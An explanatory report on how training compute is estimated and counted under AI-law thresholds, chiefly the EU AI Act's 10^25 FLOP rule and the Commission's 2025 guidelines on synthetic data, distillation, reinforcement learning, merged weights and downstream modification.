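# What counts as training compute in AI law

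## What training compute is and why the counting boundary matters

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Legislators in several places now use a compute threshold, a set amount of training compute, to decide which models a law covers. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York.

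A threshold works only if someone decides which operations count toward the total. Developers now build a model in many steps over months, often with the help of other models and sometimes on top of another company's work. Two people who agree on every fact about a model's history can still reach totals that differ several-fold if one includes steps that the other leaves out. A counting rule is the text or practice that determines which steps to include.

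A FLOP is a unit of work done, easily confused with FLOP per second, which is a speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the chip would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week and take about a thousand years to reach 10^25.

### How developers make a model

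A language model consists of a program and a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which together use text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). In pretraining, the first and usually largest training run, the developer feeds the model a broad body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the predictions slightly more accurate. A copy of the weights saved at any stage is called a checkpoint, and training can continue from it later.

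Few developers publish how much compute each stage uses, but *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives the hours of chip time for each stage of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining the larger version, which has 32 billion parameters, took about 1.05 million chip-hours. Two shorter stages followed, one on selected data and one on long documents. The developers count both as part of training the base model, though someone else might reasonably call them post-training, the name for all later training of the same model.

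Post-training usually begins with fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. Olmo 3 was then trained on pairs of answers, one better and one worse, and finally with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a task, called rollouts. A program or another model scores them, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens for the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before it answers. Post-training that version at the 32-billion-parameter size took about 97,000 chip-hours, compared with 7,000 for the version that answers directly.

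Developers often train models on synthetic data, which is data generated by a model. Generating it can take a lot of computation. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took about a quarter as much as pretraining, according to the research group Epoch AI, and the data came from a separate and stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model, usually a larger one. In the strict version, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token as well as from the finished text. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the computation used to train the teacher. A student model depends on three separate amounts of computation: training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce the outputs.

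A developer can also skip pretraining and start from somebody else's checkpoint. Cursor, which makes coding tools, built its model Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor says 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning, so the other 15% was presumably Moonshot's original training.

Developers also use compute on runs they never release. Leaving synthetic data aside, Morrison and colleagues attribute 82% of the chip-hours behind Olmo 3 to experiments, failed runs and other development work. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. Their estimates for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, are 12.3% and 22.6%. Experiments tend to use chips less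 efficiently than final runs do, so their share of operations is probably somewhat lower than their share of spending.

### Estimating the number of operations

Nobody counts operations one by one. The first of two standard estimates works from the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares this with a detailed calculation that allows for the length of the training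 texts. That calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for these the formula counts only the active parameters.

The second estimate works from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) calculates the compute used to train a Thomson Reuters model from a checkpoint of Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In the longest stage, 128 chips ran for 1,021,968 seconds (just under twelve days). Each had a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second and achieved an estimated 85% of that speed in practice, a fraction known as utilisation. Multiplying these figures gives 2.50 × 10^23 FLOP. The later stages bring the total to 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

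Running a finished model is cheaper, because no weights change:

compute for running a model ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Generating a trillion tokens of training data for another model with Llama 3.1 405B would take about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 2% of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. A rule for distillation would therefore count far more compute if it covered training the teacher model as well as running it.

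Reinforcement learning involves both generating text and training on it. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) puts it at 8 operations per parameter for each rollout token, 2 to generate the token and 6 to train on it. Generation is then a quarter of the arithmetic, but for Olmo 3 it took about eight times as long as the corresponding training step. Chips run well below their peak speed when they generate text, so multiplying chip-hours by a single utilisation rate for all stages would give a badly wrong estimate for reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues therefore use utilisation rates of 35% and 56% for their two reinforcement learning stages.

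The two methods agree fairly well. Across 23 models with enough published detail, Erben and colleagues found an average gap of about 1.4 times. Utilisation is the weakest input to the hardware method. The 85% in the Thomson calculation is well above the 20 to 60% that Erben and colleagues give as typical for language models, and at a uniform 30% the total would fall by more than half. Errors of that size matter to a developer close to a threshold. The choice of what to include can change a total much more. For example, adding Olmo 3's development work to its final runs multiplies the chip-hours by more than five.

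### Why lawmakers chose compute

Heim and Koessler made the case for compute as a legal trigger when the first thresholds were new. Their main argument rests on scaling laws, the observation that a model's prediction errors shrink steadily as pretraining compute grows. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if they are misused or malfunction. Compute also has practical advantages over the alternatives. A developer can estimate it from the training plan, so duties such as protecting the weights from theft can begin before the model exists. A cloud provider can check how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without seeing the customer's code or data. Because compute costs money (on their figures, about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26), a high threshold spares small developers. A company could tune its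 model to stay under a limit on a test score, but using less compute generally makes the model weaker.

Training compute is loosely related to prediction error, prediction error to capability, and capability to risk. Heim and Koessler therefore wanted compute thresholds to serve only as a first filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look. Tests of the model itself would then determine most of what the developer must do next.

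They recommended counting only pretraining compute, for three reasons. The scaling laws described pretraining. Fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pretraining, so leaving it out changed little. And many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so measuring each version would be a heavy burden for little gain.

The second reason has become weaker. Erben and colleagues estimate that post-training took about 20% of the compute budget of R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI attributes this partly to OpenAI's decision to focus on post-training, where extra compute brought better returns. Experiments on small models in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) suggest that the shift may continue with scale. The optimal share of compute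 for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. The experiments also produced a scaling law that covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning, which weakens the first reason too, although these models are thousands of times smaller than those AI laws target. Measuring every fine-tuned version is still as burdensome as it was in 2024.

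### Four questions behind every counting rule

A rule for counting training compute must specify which activities count, over what period, whose operations are included, and whether all operations are weighted equally. If the rule leaves any of these open, the developer calculating the total decides.

Pretraining is easy to classify as training compute, but failed experiments are harder. Erben and colleagues would exclude them because they add to general knowledge and do not shape the released model's weights. That is defensible, but some work that developers do count could also be said not to shape the weights. In the Thomson calculation, 32 chips were used during reinforcement learning only to run other models that graded the rollouts. Chen and colleagues include these chips, which account for about 6% of the total. Epoch AI observes that the compute used to train such grading models is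 usually not counted, even though the quality of the grading largely determines what reinforcement learning achieves.

The counting period needs a start and an end. Developers keep training models after release, so a total that was under the threshold in March may be over it in September. A developer who starts from a checkpoint could begin counting there or go back to the first step of pretraining. Chen and colleagues count from the checkpoint, so their figure of 4.6 × 10^23 excludes Alibaba's work on Qwen. They conclude that their model is well below the European threshold.

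Because Alibaba trained Qwen and Thomson Reuters trained the model built on it, whose operations count is in dispute as well as the start date. Thomson Reuters did not pay for Qwen's pretraining and had no say in it, yet its model depends entirely on that work. The connection can be even weaker in distillation, because the teacher model's owner may not have agreed to its use. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax had drawn more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude to train on them. A company in MiniMax's position could not report the teacher's training compute, even if a law required it, unless the teacher's owner had published the figure.

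The simplest rule for totaling training compute counts every operation equally. Erben and colleagues defend this for numerical precision. Chips work about twice as fast with numbers of half the length, but models trained with the same number of operations are about equally good either way. The case for equal weighting is weaker across stages of training. Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1-high, a model that OpenAI probably made from it with additional training in reasoning. The extra training likely used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, and the score on a set of hard science questions rose from 48% to 77%. Some of the gain came from letting o1-high think for longer before answering, so the comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the training. Epoch AI still thinks that using the same compute for more pretraining would have changed almost nothing. A weighted total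 would need a conversion rate between the stages, and nobody has measured one that holds across developers.

Bank regulators have faced a similar problem. A capital rule requires a bank to fund at least a set percentage of its assets with its owners' money, so that losses fall on the owners before they reach depositors. The percentage gets most of the public attention, but it applies only to assets that are counted as the bank's. Before 2008, many large banks held assets through conduits, which were legally separate vehicles the banks had set up, and left those assets out of the total. Similarly, when a teacher model is used to train a student model, the student's compute count may leave out the teacher's training, even if one company paid for both.

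## What the European Union counts toward 10^25 operations

Article 51(2) of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if training it took a "cumulative amount of computation" above 10^25 FLOP. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, as most large language models can. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model that has them is classified as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Its provider, the company that puts it on the European market under its own name, must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

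The article does not define "cumulative". The nearest thing to a definition is in recital 111, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals create no duties of their own. Under recital 111, the cumulative amount includes computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

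That wording rules out counting only pretraining, but it leaves much unsettled. For example, a company might train a large teacher model solely to distill it into a smaller student model. On a broad reading, training the teacher is an activity intended to enhance the student's capabilities.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill many of these gaps. The Commission, the EU's executive, is the only body that can enforce the Act against providers of general-purpose models. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a developer who counts compute differently can expect the Commission to dispute the count.

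The counting rule is in Annex A.1, paragraphs 118 to 122, of the text that the Commission approved on 18 July 2025. The cross-references in the body of that text point to paragraphs 115 and 116 for definitions, but the definitions are in paragraphs 118 and 119.

### Two meanings of training compute

The Commission gives "training compute" two meanings in paragraph 118. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it means the computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. It means the broader cumulative amount for a model with systemic risk and for any model whose developer is checking whether it belongs in that class.

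The narrow meaning of training compute applies to a lower threshold. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers of such models have lighter duties, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data.

Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^22 FLOP to train a model and another 3 × 10^22 to generate private training data for it. Only the first figure counts toward the 10^23 threshold, so the model stays below it. If both figures were a hundred times larger, the developer would have to add them for the systemic-risk test, and the total of 1.2 × 10^25 would exceed the 10^25 threshold.

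The Commission does not explain the difference. A likely reason is that the word "cumulative" and recital 111 concern only the systemic-risk test, whereas the Commission devised the 10^23 criterion itself. It wanted conditions that were "simple to check" because many small companies have to apply them.

### What goes into the cumulative count

Under the general rule in paragraph 119, providers should account for all computation that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The Commission says it cannot give a complete list because training methods are too varied and change too quickly. A new technique therefore counts unless there is a reason to leave it out.

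The European Union counts any computation that directly contributes to parameter updates. This includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the training steps in reinforcement learning, whatever their purpose, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests counts just as training it to write code does. Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, had advised against exempting safety training. Safety training is often hard to distinguish from capability training, and it can also improve capabilities.

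Under paragraph 120, the developer must count the computation used to generate synthetic data (the generating model's forward passes) if the data is not publicly accessible. This includes data the developer later discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The computation for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all 100 to select the best 10.

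Selection on that scale takes a lot of computation. Generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes 6. If the model that generates the tokens is the same size as the model trained on them, generating ten tokens for every one kept uses more than three times as much computation as the training.

Paragraph 120 does not distinguish between data a developer generates itself and data it obtains from someone else. A company that collects millions of answers from a competitor's chatbot has training data that the public cannot access, even though anyone can use the chatbot. On the ordinary meaning of the words, the company's count should include the forward passes that the competitor's model ran to produce those answers. The company would have to guess how many operations those passes took, since leading developers rarely publish the size of their models.

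### What developers may leave out

Paragraph 122 lists six kinds of computation that "need not" be included, so a developer can still count them if that makes the calculation simpler. The Commission's reasons for making them optional are stronger for some kinds than for others. It adds that the list may change as technology evolves.

The first exemption is for generating publicly accessible synthetic data. The Commission's reason is that such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. This makes sense for a developer who collects text from the internet and cannot tell which pages a model generated. But the wording also seems to cover a developer who generates a data set, publishes it and then trains on it, and the reason is much weaker there because that developer knows where the data came from. The Commission also does not say by what date the data must be public.

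Compute used for evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, does not count toward the threshold if the tests are purely diagnostic. Such tests are exempt because they do not enhance the model's capabilities.

Exempting research is harder to justify on that ground. The Commission exempts computation that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory projects that lead to better training methods. It concedes that this work contributes to capabilities but gives no reason for leaving it out. The reason Erben and colleagues give, that experiments add to general knowledge, would be adequate.

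Failed experiments in generating synthetic data are also exempt if the developer discards the results. As the 100-samples example shows, a developer who keeps one sample in a hundred counts the compute used to generate all of them, though it may count none if the whole batch proves useless. This boundary is odd but defensible, since a batch that nobody uses cannot have shaped the weights. However, a developer has some freedom to decide whether discarded data came from a failed experiment or was the rejected part of a successful one.

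The Commission gives no reason for the other three exemptions. One is the training of parent models in distillation, discussed in the next part of this section. Another is the training of auxiliary models such as reward models, which score a model's rollouts, and value functions, which predict how well an unfinished attempt will turn out. Erben and colleagues would leave out the training of an auxiliary model that stays fixed while the main model learns from it, but count it if the two models train together and each depends on the other. Value functions often learn alongside the main model, so the Commission's exemption is probably broader than theirs.

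The last exemption is for recomputed activations. Activations are the intermediate results of a forward pass, and the training algorithm needs them again to adjust the weights. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them later. Repeating the entire forward pass would raise the usual 6 operations per parameter to 8 without improving the model. Chip-hours include the time spent on this repeated work, so a developer who estimates compute from them has to take care not to count it.

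### Distillation and the original model's compute

Lawyers at the firm DLA Piper read the guidelines as adding the original model's operations to a distilled model's total. In *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the firm's blog Technology's Legal Edge, they write that the developer of a distilled or quantised version of a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP must take into account the operations used to create the original. (Quantising a model means storing its weights with fewer digits, so that it takes fewer resources to run.)

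The annex contradicts them on distillation. In the systemic-risk test, the developer may leave out the computation "used to train parent model(s) used in distillation". The 10^23 criterion also excludes this computation, because it covers only operations that directly contribute to updates in the model itself, and training a parent model updates the parent's parameters.

The lawyers' argument is stronger for quantised models. A quantised model contains the original's weights in rounded form, and a developer who reuses weights must count the computation that produced them. The same applies to a student model that starts from a trimmed copy of its teacher's weights.

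Their reading may come from paragraph 23, where the Commission explains why it understands the word "model" broadly. The Commission mentions distillation, quantisation and weight merging as techniques that blur the boundary between models, and it treats everything a provider does to a model after pretraining as part of the same model's lifecycle. One could infer from this that a company's distilled model is only a later version of its teacher, with the same compute count.

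The annex rules out that inference for the teacher's training, which is exempt "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". The phrase probably means only that the exemption covers a company's own teacher as well as somebody else's. Read literally, it would also let a developer who distils a model into itself leave out that model's own pretraining, but this cannot be right, because paragraph 119 requires all parameter updates to be counted. The annex does not settle whether a company's distilled model could share its teacher's classification because the two are legally one model, even if the student's own count is far below 10^25.

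### Rollouts and teacher probabilities

Both lists omit two large items, one of which is the generation of rollouts in reinforcement learning. Training on a rollout plainly counts, since it updates the weights. Generating one almost certainly counts too in the systemic-risk test, because it contributes to the model's capabilities and none of the six exemptions covers it. Rollouts also fit the description in paragraph 120, because they are model-generated data that the public cannot access. If so, a developer must include even the rollouts it discards.

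Leaving out generation would omit a quarter of the computation for each rollout the developer uses and all of it for each one the developer discards. In other forms of reinforcement learning, generating the training data takes a far larger share of the computation. Erben and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on the result took about 10^11, so counting only the training steps would miss more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues would include the search because its output depended on the model's state at that moment and would have been of little use for training another model.

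Whether generating rollouts counts toward the 10^23 criterion is less certain, because generating a rollout changes no weights and so may not "directly" contribute to parameter updates.

The Commission's general rule seems to require counting the compute used to score rollouts. The exemption for reward models covers training them but does not mention running them, and scoring is not purely diagnostic, because the scores determine what the model learns. Thomson Reuters included the chips that graded its model's rollouts in its calculation.

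The other missing item is the computation a teacher model uses when it supplies only next-token probabilities for existing text. Paragraph 120 applies when the teacher writes new text for a student model to learn from. Probabilities alone add no new text, so it is doubtful whether they are synthetic data. The computation used to produce them should still count under the general rule, because it contributes to the student's capabilities and the distillation exemption covers only the teacher's training.

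Erben and colleagues also conclude that running a fixed teacher model counts but training it does not. Their argument does not support this conclusion well. They would include computation whose output depends on the current state of the model being trained, but a fixed teacher assigns the same probabilities to a given text whichever student is learning from them.

If the teacher has ten times as many parameters as the student, running it takes about 20 operations per student parameter for each token, compared with 6 to train the student. Including the teacher's forward passes would raise the total from 6 to 26, more than fourfold. Because the difference is so large, the annex should address these passes explicitly.

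### How the rule changed during drafting

The Commission published a first version for comment in April 2025 through its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. The *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* proposed counting activities that were part of training or fed directly into it, and excluding any research before the main pretraining run. The final rule is broader in principle, since it starts from everything that contributes to capabilities, but it has more exemptions.

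The table compares the consultation paper, the advice of Erben and colleagues and the final text.

| Item | Consultation paper | Erben and colleagues | Final guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Counted | Left out if other models could reuse the data | Counted, including discarded samples |
| Generating public synthetic data | Counted, with no exception for public data | Left out | Left out |
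| Generating rollouts | Reinforcement learning counted; rollouts not mentioned | Counted | Not mentioned; probably counted |
| Running a teacher for its probabilities | Not mentioned | Counted | Not mentioned; probably counted |
| Training a teacher | Not mentioned | Left out if the teacher stays fixed | Left out |
| Failed experiments | Left out if before the main run | Left out | Left out |
| Accuracy | Approximations that change the result by less than 5% presumed valid | Average of two estimates | Within 30% |
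| Estimate before pretraining | Pretraining only | Declared when the developer allocates the chips | Whole cumulative amount |

Erben and colleagues disagree most with the Commission over synthetic data. They wanted to treat it like human-written text, whose production nobody counts as compute. They argued that an auditor can hardly tell whether a data set contains synthetic text, or which model wrote it, and they did not want to favour companies that buy such data over companies that generate it. But they acknowledged that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation as something to count. The Commission could hardly have followed their advice without contradicting the recital, and it applied their argument about identifying synthetic text only to public data.

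The consultation paper was more helpful than the final annex to developers who use synthetic data from other companies' models. The AI Office recognised that they might not know how much computation went into the data or how many samples the seller had rejected. It proposed accepting reasonable estimates if the developer documented the method. The final annex has no such passage on synthetic data, though the Commission accepts approximations in general when precise information is unavailable.

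Erben and colleagues also proposed that developers need not track small items in detail if these came to less than 20% of the total, but the Commission did not adopt this rule. One of their examples is a version of Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1 405B. Training it on pairs of better and worse answers took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with about 4 × 10^25 for the original model. This step raised its average test score from 58.2 to 61.2, but leaving it out barely changes the compute count.

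### The estimate and its margin of error

Developers may use any method that, in their best judgement, gives a result accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The Commission allows this margin because precise estimates are difficult, especially before training is complete. *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, lists the margin among the changes between the consultation paper and the final text. Developers must also document their assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

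If a developer reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure can be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. For any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24, the true value could exceed the threshold, but the developer does not have to notify the Commission for that reason alone. It compares its best estimate with 10^25 and, if the estimate is lower, closely monitors its compute use.

A margin of 30 per cent is fairly demanding for the methods in use. The two standard estimates differ by an average of 1.4 times, which is already more than the margin allows, so a developer who reports the lower figure would fall outside the margin if the higher one is correct. Erben and colleagues wanted developers to calculate both and report an average, but the Commission lets them choose one. The margin applies to the accuracy of the estimate, and nothing in the annex suggests that a developer may use it to leave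 out an item that belongs in the count.

All operations count equally, whatever the precision of the numbers, so switching to a shorter format saves training time but does not lower the count. In the hardware method, the developer has to use the chip's peak speed for the number format used in training. For runs that mix formats, the AI Office had earlier said to use a weighted average of the peak speeds, but the final text mentions a weighted average only for different types of chip.

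The formula based on the model's design, "6 × parameters × tokens", also lost detail. The consultation paper defined "parameters" as those active for each token, while the final version uses the total number. In the final version, the Commission also limits the formula to some "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. For a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, the developer has to work out the operations in each pass and multiply by the number of passes. The annex's eight worked calculations all cover ordinary training of small models, and none includes synthetic data, reinforcement learning or a teacher model.

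### When a developer must notify the Commission

Under Article 52(1), a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once its model meets the threshold or it becomes known that the model will meet it. The second condition can apply before training starts. According to recital 112, developers can know whether a model will cross the threshold before they finish training it, because they allocate computing resources in advance.

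The Commission therefore expects an estimate before the main pretraining run. The consultation paper limited this estimate to pretraining. The AI Office reasoned that pretraining still made up the vast majority of the total and that developers might not yet know how much compute they would use afterward. The final guidelines extend the estimate to the whole cumulative amount.

Suppose a developer plans to use 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and another 4 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning and private synthetic data. Under the earlier proposal, the first estimate would have been below the threshold. Under the final text it is 1.2 × 10^25, and the two-week notification period starts before the model exists. This approach reflects post-training's growing share of compute, but it requires developers to forecast the stage of their work they can plan least well. If the first estimate is below 10^25,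 they must keep monitoring their compute use throughout the model's lifecycle, including after release. But Recital 111 mentions only activities before deployment, and the Commission does not explain how to reconcile the two.

Erben and colleagues thought that developers would know a few weeks before pretraining that a model would cross the threshold. They doubted that such an early notification would help much in assessing risk, since there would be nothing to test. They recommended a second, more detailed report after training and a third when the model was final.

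A notification must state the estimated compute to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the provider arrived at it. The Commission does not ask for a separate figure for each stage, so if a provider left out its rollouts, the Commission would have to discover the omission from that description.

Crossing the threshold creates a presumption, which the provider can contest in the same notification. It must present evidence, such as actual or forecast test results, that the model does not match the most advanced models. The Commission will also consider how far the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The provider cannot rely on safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with well-managed risks still has those risks. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can classify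 the model itself and, since 2 August 2026, impose a fine. According to the AI Office, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Changes since July 2025

The guidelines appear to be unchanged. The download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 18 July 2025 as the publication date and lists no later version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update for clients, dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another, but both dates are probably mistakes. The update describes the content of the 2025 text, including the 10^23 criterion, and the first date is exactly a year after the real one.

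*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Mayer Brown's summary of the changes lists new deadlines for high-risk systems, a ban on apps that produce fake nude images and several smaller changes, but nothing that affects the compute count. In September 2026, the online edition of the law at *AI Act Documents* still had 10^25 in Article 51(2).

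The Commission can change that number without a new law. Article 51(3) lets it amend the threshold and add other indicators of capability through delegated acts, which are rules the Commission makes under powers granted in a law. Erben and colleagues had recommended 10^26 because they thought 10^25 would capture too many older models. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. He expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the following months.

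No delegated act seems to have followed. Even if such an act raised the threshold to 10^26, developers would still count the same operations, because Annex A.1 would not change. To change what counts, the Commission would have to revise its guidelines, which it can do whenever it thinks experience or new technology requires it.

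## Checkpoints, merged weights and modified models in the European guidelines

Developers usually release a model, train it further and release it again, while other companies download it and train it too. Applying the 10^25 threshold requires deciding which of these versions are the same model and whose training counts towards its compute. The AI Act does not clearly settle this, so most of the answers come from the Commission's guidelines.

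### When successive versions are one model

Under paragraph 23 of the guidelines, the lifecycle of a general-purpose model begins when the "large pre-training run" starts. By this the European Commission means the run on a large amount of data that builds the model's general capabilities. Any later work on the model by the provider, or by another company on its behalf, is part of the same model, whether it happens before or after release.

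The compute count therefore keeps growing after release, even if the provider gives the new version a new name. Suppose a provider releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, then uses another 1.2 × 10^24 for each of two updates. The total is 9.2 × 10^24 after the first update and 1.04 × 10^25 after the second, which takes the model over the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The provider may have to notify the Commission while it is still planning the second update.

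The AI Office's consultation paper had proposed treating a provider's own modification as a distinct model if it took more compute than a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for systemic-risk duties. Orrick points out that in the final text, a provider's own later development never creates a new model. Under the proposal, a distinct model would have needed its own documentation and risk assessment, but its compute count would still have included the training behind the weights it reused.

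The rule is harder to apply when a provider makes several versions of a model. Suppose a provider pretrains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, then makes a coding version and a medical version, using 6 × 10^23 FLOP for each. Including pretraining, each version used 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. But if both versions belong to one lifecycle, they count as one model with a total of 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. The wording of paragraph 23 supports the larger figure, because it places "any subsequent development" in the same lifecycle, but the smaller figure fits the purpose of the threshold better, since neither version benefited from the other's training. The guidelines contain no example of this kind.

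### Merged, averaged and reused weights

A developer can make a new model by averaging or merging existing weights. Averaging several checkpoints from one run often improves a model's performance on unfamiliar material, and merging models trained on different data can combine their strengths. A developer can also start training from existing weights instead of random numbers. In all these cases, paragraph 121 requires the developer to include the compute used to train the weights that went into the new model.

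The Commission does not explain how to count compute when merged weights share part of their training history. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, makes two specialised versions with a further 1 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and merges them. Adding the two versions' totals gives 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which counts the base model twice. Counting each operation once gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the shared base once, which must be right because the developer trained it only once.

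Erben and colleagues would be more lenient when a developer uses several finished models as the starting point for a mixture-of-experts model, which consists of many sub-networks and uses only some of them for each token. If ten models had each taken 10^25 FLOP, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest single contribution, 10^25, whereas the Commission's wording suggests counting the sum, 10^26. They argue that combining models mostly pools capabilities that already exist, but acknowledge that a company could exploit this approach by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones.

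A company could instead keep the ten models separate and send each question to whichever is best at answering it. Paragraph 121 would not apply because the weights are not combined, and Erben and colleagues would not add up the models' compute either.

### Why a checkpoint counts and a teacher does not

Paragraph 122 lets developers leave out the compute used to train the parent model in distillation. Suppose a company has a model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and wants a smaller one. If it trims the large model's weights and trains the result with another 10^24 FLOP, the count is 2.1 × 10^25. If it starts from random weights and uses the large model as a teacher, the 2 × 10^25 is not counted and the total may stay well below the threshold, even though the two small models could be equally capable.

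The Commission doesn't explain the difference. It may be that the original training directly produced the weights a developer reuses, whereas training a teacher changes only the teacher's weights. Erben and colleagues make direct contribution to the released model's weights their main test. But the Commission also counts generating private synthetic data, even though generating it changes no weights.

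Many developers can start from the same checkpoint, just as many students can learn from the same teacher, so reuse doesn't justify exempting teachers but not checkpoints either. A more practical reason is that a developer may not know how much compute went into somebody else's teacher. But a developer who downloads a checkpoint may not know its compute either, and the exemption also covers a company's own teachers, whose compute it does know.

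The best reason is probably that a copy of a model's weights has all the capabilities that the original training produced, while a student model has only what it managed to learn from the teacher's outputs. Erben and colleagues note that it is exceptionally difficult to measure how much the compute used for one model improves the data it produces for another. Even a measured improvement could not reliably be converted into a number of operations.

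This argument supports counting less than the full amount of a teacher's training compute, but not necessarily none of it. The Commission also applies the argument inconsistently. Erben and colleagues think that merging brings diminishing returns too, yet the Commission does not discount the compute of merged models. The Commission therefore has some principled reason to treat checkpoints and teachers differently, but its choice to count either all of the compute or none of it is mainly a matter of convenience.

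### The one-third test for downstream modifiers

Different rules apply when a company other than the original provider, called a downstream modifier, trains the model further. The Act allows that such training may create a new model but does not specify when the modifier becomes its provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, the modifier becomes the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

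A modifier that exceeds this threshold has the ordinary duties of a provider, but only for its own changes. For example, it must document the modification and summarise the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties.

In 2025, the Commission thought few modifications would be large enough. Cursor's Composer 2.5 probably would be, since Cursor seems to have used more than five times as much compute as Moonshot.

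The Commission made the test relative so that it would treat large and small models equally. Training on a given amount of text takes more operations if the model has more parameters. Under the standard formula, the number of parameters cancels out:

modification compute ÷ original compute ≈ (6 × parameters × new tokens) ÷ (6 × parameters × original tokens) = new tokens ÷ original tokens

For ordinary training, then, a modifier becomes a provider if it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original provider did. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its limit is 5.2 trillion. The limit would be the same for a model with a tenth of the parameters trained on the same text, but it changes with the amount of text the original developer used. A modifier who trains on 2 trillion tokens becomes a provider if the original model was trained on 3 trillion, but not if the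 original model was Llama 3.1 405B.

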